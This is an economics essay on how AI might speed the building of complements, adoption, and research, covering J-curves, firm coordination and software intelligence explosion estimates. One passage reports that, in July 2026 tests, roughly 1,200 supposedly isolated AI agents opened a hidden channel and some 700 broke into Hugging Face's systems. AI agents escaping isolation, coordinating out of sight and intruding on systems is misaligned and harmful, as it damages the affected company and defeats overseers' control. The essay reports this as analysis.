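The main version of the model holds the price of AI constant relative to wages, but the price of computing has been falling quickly. Baily and colleagues calculate that a given amount of computing power on Nvidia's graphics chips became about 24% cheaper each year between 2007 and 2024. Cheaper AI would bring more rivals into research and so strengthen the pressure towards closer combinations.

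Firms are also likely to be less ambitious than would be best for society, because they ignore what later inventors gain from their work. Bazzichi and colleagues show that, with the number of research firms held constant, somewhat more distant combinations would be better whenever a typical discovery adds less than about 172% to the stock of knowledge, as almost any real discovery does. They suggest longer protection from rivals might encourage more ambitious research. But stronger protection for AI developers could also reduce what their users earn from inventing, an objection Bresnahan and Trajtenberg raised to similar proposals for chip makers.

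The evidence on whether AI narrows research is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%. Another study found that basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown increased after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. Neither study is a good test of the model, since academic scientists rarely earn monopoly profits. AI could also narrow research simply because it works best where data is plentiful.

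The economist Joshua Gans has argued for the opposite order. In his models, moderately capable AI encourages scientists to fill gaps in well-understood fields, and only very capable AI leads them to attempt more novel work.

### Owning both AI and the inventions that use it

One way around these problems is for the same firm to own both the technology and the inventions that go with it. Detroit Edison could lend motors to factories, but it could hardly have designed products for every industry that used them. An AI developer might be able to do so if its systems can do much of the inventing.

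The earlier illustration can show what this would achieve. Suppose a developer sells AI to two users, and its z and each user's T produce a joint payoff of 0.5·T·z. As before, separate firms each receive half the joint payoff, and research costs half the square of the level reached.

| Arrangement | z | T of user 1 | T of user 2 | Total payoff after research costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate firms | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
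| Developer merges with user 1 and still sells to user 2 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Developer merges with user 1 and stops selling to user 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| One firm owns everything | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

A merger between the AI supplier and user 1 removes the vertical externality between them, because the merged firm receives their whole joint payoff. User 2 also gains, since it can buy better AI, but the merged firm still ignores part of that gain. The horizontal externality also remains, because user 2 ignores how its own inventions help user 1 by making better AI worthwhile.

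If the merged firm refuses to sell to user 2, the total falls below what three separate firms would achieve. In the illustration, it has no reason to refuse, but it might have one if the two users sold competing products. A single owner of everything would eliminate both externalities but leave customers with no other supplier, a harm the table does not include.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a merger between an AI developer and a company that adapts its model for customers. The adapting company no longer pays a fee to use the model, so it puts more work into adapting it, and the experience makes later work cheaper. But the merger also ties the company to one developer, even if a rival later releases a model that is easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues find that the merger raises profits and benefits customers and society as a whole if experience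 with a particular model is valuable enough, but can have the opposite effects if it is not. Their analysis includes only one adapting company and holds the quality of the underlying AI constant, so it leaves out the horizontal externality and any effect of the merger on the developer's own research.

Governments could subsidise users' purchases of AI instead, but Xu and colleagues show how this can backfire. A developer that charges a low fee to win long-term customers may raise it if the subsidy makes a high fee more profitable. In one of their examples, a subsidy of 0.5 per unit raises the fee from 0.8 to 2.5. Users then pay more than before and do less to adapt the technology. This happens only in part of the range they study, and in other cases a small subsidy benefits developers, users and customers.

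Ownership also affects how many AI developers survive. *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) describes fierce competition between the leading developers, but also finds large economies of scale and scope that could concentrate the market. A model is expensive to train and comparatively cheap to run, and the same model can serve many industries. If AI also speeds up AI research, the developer with the best internal model may extend its lead. Owning the inventions built on that model would bring in more money for research and could deny rivals customers and data. But rivals can copy published methods, and a developer can't charge as much if users can easily switch models.

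Large internet companies are an early example of joint ownership. Amazon was using machine learning to forecast demand in 2009 and Google was using it in search by 2011, but Baily and colleagues date its wider spread among other firms to around 2018. Owning both the technology and its uses may have helped these companies move first. But they had also been digital from the start, so they had much less to reorganise than an ordinary manufacturer or hospital.

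## Why complements took decades, and which delays AI can shorten

Manufacturers had far more to reorganise when they adopted electricity than internet companies did when they adopted AI. Devine counts 45 years from the first electric motor in a factory to 1929, by which time motors had largely replaced steam engines. Electric motors made little visible difference for about the first fifteen of those years.

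Complements took decades partly because people had to invent and build them, and partly because people had to wait, for instance for old machinery to wear out. AI can shorten some of these delays much more than others.

### Sowing before reaping

While people are building complements, they are not producing anything else. Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg built a growth model around this in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998). In the model, a new general-purpose technology does not raise output until enough compatible inputs exist. During the "time to sow", some workers develop those inputs while the rest carry on with the old technology, so total output grows slowly or even falls. Once there are enough inputs, producers switch to the new technology and growth picks up, until the next general-purpose technology arrives and the cycle starts again.

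Suppose 100 workers each make one unit a year with the old technology. When a new one arrives, ten of them move to developing complements and together finish two a year. A worker using the new technology makes 0.6 units a year, plus 0.05 for each complement, so the other 90 start to produce more by switching only after four years, when there are eight complements. Output stays at 90 units a year until then, rises by nine a year afterward, and passes 100 in the sixth year.

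If AI made the ten developers five times as productive, they would finish eight complements in under ten months. Alternatively, two developers could finish them in the original four years, and output would fall by only 2%. AI that builds complements can therefore shorten the time to sow or reduce the output lost during it.

The dip in this example is large because a tenth of the workforce moves. In real economies, formal research employs a much smaller share of workers, so it could hardly cause a noticeable slump by itself. The model fits history better if sowing also includes training staff and rearranging workplaces.

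Industries also adopt a new technology at different times. In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Helpman and Trajtenberg found that each adopting sector sets off its own two-phase cycle, and sustained growth comes only at the end of the sequence. If AI let many sectors build their complements at once, their slow phases would coincide, and the economy might have one deeper but shorter dip.

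Productivity gains can be slow to arrive even when a technology is cheap. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that productivity slowed more in the era of information technology than in the era of electricity, even though the price of information technology fell steeply and kept falling.

### Factories that were still good enough

The economist Paul David examined the history of electrification in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when computers seemed to have done little for productivity. David argued that many manufacturers had steam-era plants that still worked, and scrapping them did not pay. Owners often used one large electric motor to turn the existing shafts and belts for a group of machines, which left the machines where they were. The new layouts spread first in young, growing industries, which were building new factories anyway. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design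 such factories, and few had any experience at first.

When the gains came, they were widespread. David found that productivity grew faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s in 13 of the 14 major branches of US manufacturing. The exception was transportation equipment, where productivity had already grown unusually fast in the 1910s.

An AI system in 1900 could have made up for the shortage of experienced designers, but a better floor plan would not have made it worthwhile to knock down a sound building.

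### The productivity J-curve

Some of the early slump may exist only in the statistics. When a firm spends a year retraining its staff and rewriting its procedures, it creates a lasting asset, which economists call intangible capital, but statisticians mostly record the cost and miss the asset. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2020) show in *The Productivity J-Curve* that official figures therefore understate productivity growth while firms are building this capital and overstate it later, when the capital brings in extra output. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a letter J.

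The next table shows this process in a hypothetical firm whose labour and ordinary capital stay at 100. Measured productivity is goods sold divided by 100. Full productivity also counts new intangibles as output and the services of existing ones as an input.

| Stage | Goods sold | New intangibles built | Services from earlier intangibles | Measured productivity | Full productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
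| Before adoption | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Early building | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Later building | 98 | 10 | 8 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Harvest | 108 | 0 | 8 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity rises by 20% from its low point to the harvest, although full productivity never changes. The gain is the return on an earlier investment that nobody counted. Any real improvement in technology would raise measured productivity further.

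Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated in 2018 that, after correcting for hidden investment, most of it connected with software, US total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The widening gap implies that official statistics understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. The researchers found that AI's contribution to the gap was small at the time but growing. Their estimate depends on inferring the size of assets that nobody observes directly, partly from firms' stock market values, which can also rise for other reasons.

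If AI could build the same intangibles for a fifth of the cost, the firm in the table would give up only 2 units of sales in the early stage instead of 10, and its J-curve would nearly disappear. If firms across a country used AI this way, hidden investment would explain less of any weakness in the country's productivity figures. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports that the economist Jason Furman sees early signs of a small productivity gain from AI but considers the evidence debatable. The figures for 2026 are still hard to interpret because either heavy hidden investment or a technology that has not yet achieved much would produce them.

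### Code and design

AI now builds software faster than any other complement. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervised Claude as it translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs with about 535,000 lines of code, into the programming language Rust in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. According to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), one engineer did most of this work with a team's support and put the AI bill at about $120,000. He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two, which would make the project roughly three to seven times faster.

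Rewriting existing software is a favourable case for AI, because the old program already shows what the new one should do and programmers can test the new one against it. A hospital that wants software for a new way of treating patients has no earlier program to compare it with.

Results for ordinary firms are much weaker. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. It compares changes at firms that had adopted AI coding tools with changes over the same period at firms that adopted later or not at all. The difference measures the effect of AI if both groups would otherwise have changed alike.

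Coding agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, raised the number of lines of code added by 30%. But firms did not complete significantly more software tasks or projects, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. They found no sign that firms were taking on bigger tasks, which would have hidden a gain. Review delayed the extra code, as reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent a larger share of the code back for revision.

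The data end in March 2026, so they don't cover the strongest agents. The results also average over everyone at a firm that adopted the tools, including people who rarely used them. Even so, the results show how a firm can write code much faster without getting much more working software if people still have to check all the code at their old pace.

### Physical equipment

AI has an advantage over electricity because many of its uses need only the computers that offices already have. When the complement is a machine or a building, AI can design it and plan the work, but someone has to make, deliver and install it. The owner also has to decide that the old one is no longer good enough, as David argued about steam-era plants.

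Robots might take over some of this work. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and failing once in every 25 attempts would frequently interrupt a busy line. General-purpose language models control robots less reliably. In Artificial Analysis's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 simulated attempts.

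A humanoid robot can work in a building designed for people, so a factory can use it without first changing its layout. Factories could also use large electric motors to turn their old shafts and belts without changing the layout, but those motors brought only a small part of the gain from electricity. If robots follow that pattern, the bigger improvement will come from factories designed around them, which take longer to build.

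The need for physical work can limit how much AI increases scientific output. According to EconoTimes, the economist Ben Jones and co-authors estimated the effect of AI doing all the research work that needs no physical activity. Output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology.

### Skills and reorganisation

The review problem in Chen and Stratton's firms is partly organisational. When code was slow to write, it made sense for a colleague to read every change. Once agents write much of it, a firm might do better with more automatic tests and human review only where mistakes would be expensive. A firm can't buy that arrangement ready-made, because it has to find out which checks it can safely drop, and its engineers have to learn to supervise work they used to do themselves.

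*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) cites emerging evidence that firms remove layers of management when they adopt AI. In Farach's model, AI makes people easier to coordinate, so each manager can oversee more of them. AI would then supply part of the new organisation that it makes necessary.

AI might also help successful arrangements spread. Much of what a mature firm knows about running its business is in the heads of its staff, where competitors cannot easily get at it. Eduard Talamàs and Martin Beraja, in research summarised by the business school IESE (2026), consider how AI could put more of this know-how into a form that other firms can use. They calculate that its spread could as much as double US output over the long run, though this upper estimate is little guide to the next few years. Electricity could not shorten this delay, because an electric motor could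 not record how the best factory used it.

New firms have no old routines to change. If AI helps them start up and learn what established firms know, an industry could reorganise mainly through new firms replacing old ones, much as factory layouts designed for electric power spread first through new factories. How long this took would depend on how quickly customers switched to the new firms.

### Law and trust

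Some delays exist because people want to know whether a product is safe before they rely on it. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). AI could help plan a trial, find patients and write up the results. But if a side effect takes two years to appear, AI cannot make it appear sooner, although good enough computer simulations might eventually replace some tests on people.

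Narayanan and Kapoor had made a broader version of this argument in 2025. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they wrote that AI use in high-stakes settings lags decades behind invention, largely for safety reasons.

Good safety figures may not be enough to win permission. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California still barred the cars from freeways in November 2026, after several of them drove into a construction closure. Kapoor and colleagues regard resistance to self-driving cars as protecting the status quo at the expense of progress. But the ban also had a specific cause, and a regulator cannot tell from a low average crash rate how a car will behave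 in an unusual situation.

### What faster software does to a ten-year delay

Suppose a new use of AI would once have taken ten years to produce benefits: four years of software work, three years to get the equipment, and three years of reorganisation and approval. The table shows how the total changes as AI speeds up different parts.

| What AI speeds up | Software | Equipment | Reorganisation and approval | Total years |
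|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Software, ten times | 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 6.4 |
| Software, without limit | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Software ten times, equipment twice | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.9 |
| Software ten times, everything else twice | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

Programming ten times faster removes just over a third of the delay. After that, even instant programming would save less than five months more, whereas halving the time it takes to get the equipment would save a year and a half. Equipment and reorganisation are the weak links in this case.

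The saving also depends on the order of the work. If the firm could do everything at the same time, the original delay would be the four years the software takes, and faster programming would cut it only to three. If faster programming creates a queue for review, as it did in the firms Chen and Stratton studied, some of the saving disappears.

These delays also limit how short each round of the loop between AI developers and their users can become, and explosive growth would need the rounds to keep getting shorter. With software ten times faster, 30 years would hold nearly five rounds instead of three. But as long as equipment, reorganisation and approval take six years, any round that depends on them will take at least that long, however good the software gets.

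### Can AI agents replace the organisation?

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will set the pace. They don't treat the obstacles as permanent. Once someone has identified clinical trials as the bottleneck in medicine, they argue, the next step is to ask how to make trials faster. They contrast this with what they call technological determinism, the view that superintelligent AI will simply remove such obstacles. They find this view among many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics.

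Some people who expect AI to shorten these delays explain how an obstacle could disappear. The essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes hypothetical companies run and staffed entirely by AI systems. Today's firms spend years finding and training good people, but an AI firm could copy its best engineer, knowledge included, a million times, and could copy a good manager too. The essay predicts that such firms would grow and improve at unprecedented speed. Existing companies would then have little time to reorganise before the AI firms overtook them.

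For this to work, the copies have to cooperate well, and the evidence so far is discouraging. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines failures from 1,642 recorded runs in which several AI agents worked together, and finds that nearly all of them fit the standard list of problems that human organisations have to solve. Replacing people with AI therefore does not remove the need for organisation, though AI agents might solve these problems differently.

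Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, turn this into a theory of when AI will transform the economy. The three work at Google DeepMind. They separate competence, meaning skill at tasks such as coding, from coordination, meaning the ability to work with others. Greater competence raises output per worker in a firm of any size. Better coordination lets the firm grow larger before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims cancel out the benefits of size. In their main example, the most productive number of workers is

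m* = 1.75 / (1 − y) − 1

where y is the average coordination ability of the firm's workers, human or AI. Competence does not appear in the formula at all.

| Average coordination, y | Most productive firm size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| above 1 | no limit |

The theory has a competence threshold, which AI crosses when it beats every human at every task, and a coordination threshold, which it crosses when y exceeds 1. Beyond the coordination threshold, a larger firm always produces more per worker, so one AI firm could take over a large enough market even if its agents were only moderately skilled. If AI crosses only the competence threshold, goods become cheaper and people move to different work, but AI firms stay about as small as before.

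Human teams can also remain competitive with AI that is better than the average person. In one example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. Each is limited by their weaker skill, so each has an overall competence of 1.8 when working alone. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each task and has an overall competence of 5. A test that compares one AI system with one person misses this advantage.

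Imas and colleagues argue that AI has changed the economy so little because current systems coordinate badly, even though they match or exceed people at many tasks. One 2025 study they cite found that groups of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, depending on the system. Another from the same year found that adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39% to 70% worse. In September 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown credited coordination between agents with less than 10% of recent breakthroughs.

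One of their examples is harder to interpret. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown because the agents acted on false beliefs and neglected their assigned tasks. But the agents organised a joint break-in through a channel nobody gave them, so they were able to coordinate but had no reason to do it for the work people wanted.

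Change could also come suddenly. In one version of the example, AI is less than half as good as a human specialist at the specialist's best task, and only its coordination improves. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until AI's coordination reaches about 0.85, well short of the threshold of 1. AI firms then become cheaper than human ones, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. Small firms and steady employment would therefore be weak evidence that no large change was near. Imas expects the effects to appear in wages first. In the main example, AI that only matches the average person already cuts specialists' wages from 4.15 to 2.90 while everyone stays employed.

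These numbers come from an economy of 14 people and an equation that Imas and colleagues call a little "ad hoc". Chen and Stratton's results suggest another reason for AI's small effect so far. In the firms they studied, the delay arose between AI and the people checking its work, so better cooperation among agents would not have removed it unless the firms also trusted agents to do the checking.

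The theory also assumes that firms form and reorganise instantly and need no new buildings or permits. The ten-year illustration allows three years for reorganisation and approval. If reorganisation takes two of them, new AI-run firms with nothing to reorganise would cut the remaining delay from 6.4 years to 4.4. Getting the equipment would still take three of those years, and approval one.

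## When machines do the research: diminishing returns and the threshold

AI can shorten the wait between an invention and its benefits, and it could also speed up invention itself by taking over research. Growth could then explode, depending on whether the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

A technology that helps to improve itself does not have to take off. Let S be the level of such a technology, and keep the number of researchers constant. The ideas production function then becomes

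dS/dt = S^(1−β)

If β is below 1, a higher S makes S rise faster, so the technology helps improve itself. But the growth rate of S is S^(−β), which falls as S rises if β is positive. Suppose S starts at 1. After two years it reaches 4 if β is 0.5, 7.4 if β is 0, and infinity if β is −0.5. When β is 0.5, S is rising twice as fast after two years as at the start, but its growth rate has halved.

A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find as technology advances, which is the opposite of what economists see in the American data. Aghion and colleagues consider whether AI could reverse the trend. Ideas may be getting harder to find partly because people need ever longer to learn what others already know, and an AI system could take in far more of that knowledge. But they point out that if researchers find the easiest ideas first, AI will also be left with the hard ones.

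### Machines that output can buy

Explosive growth is still possible with a positive β if research input grows fast enough. Research input can grow this fast when machines do the research, because better technology raises output and the extra output can pay for more machines.

Aghion and colleagues work through several versions of this loop. In one, machines do all the production and technology improves at a constant rate. If each machine produces goods worth half its own value every year and the economy invests a fifth of its output, the number of machines grows by 10% a year, ignoring wear and tear. Once technology has doubled, the number grows by 20% a year. Growth keeps accelerating as technology improves, but it never becomes infinite.

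In another version, people produce all the goods and machines do all the research. Output is A·L, where L is a constant number of workers, and the economy invests a fixed share of it in machines, K. With λ at 1, no wear and tear, and suitable units, the two growth rates are

growth of A = K / A^β

growth of K = A / K

Multiplying them together cancels K:

growth of A × growth of K = A^(1−β)

Suppose β is below 1 and the two growth rates stay equal. The ratio of A to K would then be constant, and so would the growth of K. But the product of the two rates would keep rising with A, so they cannot both be constant. Aghion and colleagues show that A eventually grows faster than K. The square of A's growth rate is then larger than the product, which means

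growth of A > A^((1−β)/2)

A growth rate that rises with a power of A reaches infinity in finite time. The threshold for β is therefore 1 instead of 0. Since λ is 1 here, this is equivalent to requiring that r, the returns to research, exceed 1.

The threshold is easier to see if the number of machines doing research grows in proportion to output. Each doubling of technology then doubles the number of these machines. If β is 0.5, research also becomes 1.41 times as hard, so twice as many machines raise the growth rate by 41%. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, which is the path that reaches infinity after 34 years. If β is 3.1, a central estimate for the US economy, research becomes 8.6 times as hard and the growth rate falls by more than three quarters.

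Aghion and colleagues also consider an AI system whose intelligence explodes before economic output does. Output might not explode at all if production still depends on physical tasks that the system cannot speed up. It would explode if the system found ways to improve those tasks without limit.

### How much the machines have to do

Growth can also explode when machines do only part of the work, if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. Aghion and colleagues found this, although Charles Jones later marked the last step of their proof as wrong in his copy of the chapter. He credits Philip Trammell with a correct proof and links to another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

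Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give a short way to reach the condition. Let h be the share of production that still depends on human labour, and m the share of research that depends on machines. With the number of people constant,

output ∝ A · K^(1−h)

growth of A ∝ K^m / A^β

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If machines keep pace with output, K is proportional to A · K^(1−h), and therefore to A^(1/h). Putting this into the second equation gives

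growth of A ∝ A^(m/h − β)

Growth explodes if the exponent is positive, that is, if β·h is less than m.

Both shares depend on how much AI has automated. If labour's share of output was 1−α and AI takes over a fraction f_Y of its tasks, h is (1−α)(1−f_Y). If capital's share in research was γ and AI takes over a fraction f_A of the rest, m is γ + f_A(1−γ). The condition becomes

β(1−α)(1−f_Y) < γ + f_A(1−γ)

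If β is 3.1, the labour share is 0.6 and the capital share in research is 0.1, then without AI the left side is 1.86 and the right side is 0.1. The economy is therefore far from explosive growth. Automating all research raises the right side only to 1, so AI would also have to do about 46% of production tasks to bring the left side below 1.

| Share of research tasks automated | Share of production tasks that must also be automated |
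|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 25% | 83% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 75% | 58% |
| 100% | 46% |

If AI advanced equally in both, growth would become explosive at about 64%. Automating production has such a large effect because it makes the number of machines rise more when technology improves. Doubling technology eventually multiplies the number of machines by about 3.2 when labour's share is 0.6, and by 10 when it is 0.3.

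These percentages understate how much automation is needed. If the elasticity is below 1, the tasks left to people eventually limit growth, and machines have to do all of them before growth can explode. The condition also treats technology as a single quantity, and it changes when software, chips and the rest of the economy improve at different rates.

### Automating research alone

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone may not transform growth. If people and machines are poor substitutes in production, extra machines add little output unless technology improves too, so r has to exceed 1. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, r only has to exceed labour's share of output, 0.6. Bloom and colleagues estimated an r of about a third for the US economy, which is too low in either case.

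Automated research would still raise growth somewhat. Trammell and Korinek calculate that with an r of one third, long-run technological growth would rise from a third to half of the population growth rate. If population grew by 1% a year, technology would improve by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%.

The temporary effect could be much larger. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the world's Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, about as many as there are human researchers. The stock of chips had been doubling roughly every ten months.

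Suppose research effort rises tenfold and then stays constant, with β at 3.1 and λ at 1. Technological growth jumps from 1.3% to 13% a year, but the growth rate halves in about two and a half years. After a decade, technology is 68% better than at the start, compared with 14% at the old rate. A boom like this might also produce the robots and software needed to automate production, so Trammell and Korinek expect that an acceleration from automated research, even if temporary in theory, could become permanent in practice.

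### How well economists know r

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research input. This is valid if both have been growing steadily for long enough. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, did this with Bloom and colleagues' American data. From 1948 to 2014, total factor productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own method gave 0.32.

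Erdil and colleagues then fitted an equation that allows for random ups and downs in productivity. It gave an r of about 0.25, close to the earlier figures. But they could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that this measure of research had no effect on productivity. They concluded that the data give only weak evidence that research drives productivity.

Research and productivity both rose fairly smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974, so it is hard to tell whether productivity responded to research or simply rose alongside it. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for measuring λ and β separately. The ratio r is easier to estimate, but only if one already assumes that research affects productivity.

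Research presumably matters, so the estimate is still useful. The bigger problem is deciding which research and which productivity gains to count. New technology may depend on research abroad or in other fields, and the productivity figures include gains that don't come from new ideas. If better use of talent explains 0.3 of the 1.3 percentage points of recent productivity growth, as Jones suggests, r falls by about a quarter.

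Another correction raises the estimate of r. The average ability of researchers may have declined as research has employed a larger share of the population. The economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu estimate that r would be about 0.6 without this effect, according to Trammell and Korinek. AI developers could avoid the decline by running more copies of their best system.

With an r of 0.25, reaching the threshold would require automating all research and about 58% of production tasks. With an r of 0.6, automating all research would put the economy right at the threshold, because the left side of the one-sector condition would be exactly 1 even if AI did no production.

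### Software that improves itself on the same chips

For some technologies, r may be far higher than for the economy as a whole. The efficiency of computer chips doubled about every 18 months for decades, while the workforce doing chip research grew about a fifth as fast. As Trammell and Korinek explain, this implies an r of about 5, though the true figure is lower if chip makers benefited from research in other industries. But better chips have to be manufactured before they can improve AI.

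Software avoids this delay. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the amount of computing hardware stayed fixed. A more efficient system needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more copies of it, which then do more research.

If the number of AI researchers is proportional to the level of software, S, research input R is also proportional to S. The ideas production function becomes

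dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β) · S^λ

The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so it rises as S grows if λ is greater than β. Software therefore improves explosively if its r exceeds 1, even without extra output or new chips.

Forethought illustrates this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the chips can run two researchers instead of one. Each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before in the "fizzle" scenario, and 1.5 times as many in the "explosion" scenario.

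| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, fizzle | Months, fizzle | Papers needed, explosion | Months, explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both cases, while the number of researchers doubles each time. The difficulty grows faster than the number of researchers in the fizzle, where r is 0.63, and more slowly in the explosion, where r is 1.71. If each doubling needed exactly twice as many papers, r would be 1 and every doubling would take two months.

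The example leaves out improvements that make each researcher more capable. Forethought's wider definition of software progress includes them because it counts any change that doubles AI's useful thinking as one doubling.

### Is r for software above 1?

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less computing power a newer program needs to match an older one. Erdil and colleagues applied this measure to improvements in Stockfish, a free chess program, between 2013 and 2024. A gain of 100 points on Elo, the standard rating scale for chess, is roughly equivalent to doubling the computing power. Progress was uneven, with a jump in 2020 when the programmers added a neural network.

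Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three areas of AI, measuring research by the number of published papers. Their central estimates are all above 1 and are highest for language models, but they are uncertain enough that r could be below 1.

They also tried a measure based on OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, when its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. Computing accounted for about two thirds of research costs, so they gave it two thirds of the weight, which means research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Meanwhile, better software cut the computing power needed to train a language model of a given quality to about a third each year. Dividing the logarithm of the yearly growth in software efficiency by the logarithm of the yearly growth in research input gives an r of about 0.96.

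| Field | Estimate of r | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | Erdil and colleagues; Bloom and colleagues |
| Chess program | 0.8 | Forethought |
| Language models, research at OpenAI | 0.96 | Calculated from Ho and Whitfill |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | 1.1 | Forethought |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) | Forethought |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | Forethought |
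| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 | Forethought |
| Computer chips | about 5 | Bloom and colleagues |

The software figures that Forethought reports come from Epoch AI, the research organisation where Erdil and colleagues worked and which published Ho and Whitfill's article, so they are not fully independent of one another. Several also measure something slightly different from what the argument needs. For example, the figure for image recognition concerns the cost of training a system, but the number of AI researchers depends on the cost of running one.

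Forethought suggests an r of about 1 to 4 for AI software as a whole. Much of that range comes from judgement. By Forethought's judgement, r could be up to twice as high because separate improvements can multiply each other, and up to twice as high again because efficiency figures miss new capabilities. Both adjustments are reasonable, but nobody has measured them well.

All these estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and researchers used much of it for experiments. Forethought lowers its range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware. Ho and Whitfill make a larger adjustment, cutting r by two thirds, which puts all their estimates below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses one standard formula in which even unlimited AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

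Other errors can make the estimate of r too low. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models use ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from image recognition. University research probably grew more slowly than research at AI companies, so counting it would lower the growth of research input and raise r, although some academic ideas may not work at the scale of the largest models.

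Forethought considers a software explosion "at least decently likely" once AI can do all the research. The evidence makes it a serious possibility, but it doesn't show that r is above 1 when computing power is fixed. Even if r is below 1, progress could be fast at first. If r were 0.7, each doubling would take only about 35% longer than the one before.

### Would AI face the same returns as people?

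Every estimate of r describes research that people did or directed. Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why AI might do better. Extra human researchers are separate brains that can exchange thoughts only slowly, while extra computing power can go into one larger, closely connected system, which may reduce duplicated work and raise λ. A large system might also be able to work with combinations of ideas too big for a person to keep in mind. If ideas get harder to find partly because people cannot do this, β would be lower for AI.

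Other differences could make r lower. When computing power was growing, each increase let researchers try methods at a scale that had not been possible before, and some of these methods were probably easy to find. Researchers with fixed hardware would not get these new opportunities. AI research may also need information that comes only from using products in the real world. Trammell and Korinek note that language models improved quickly after developers learned to use the vast text on the internet. If further progress depends on recording what people learn at work, it may grow only as fast as the economy, however many AI researchers there are.

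The returns must also fall to zero eventually, because a given set of chips can do only so much. Forethought sees no reason why this limit should be just above human ability. The first systems able to do all AI research will probably take far more computation to train than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests a lot of room for improvement. But r could drop below 1 long before software reached the physical limit.

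A more basic objection is that the ideas production function may be wrong at such speeds. It sets no limit on how much research people or machines can do at the same time. If λ is 1, a million times as many researchers make progress a million times as fast. Ho and Whitfill find this implausible because even an unlimited number of the best AI researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes. The AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

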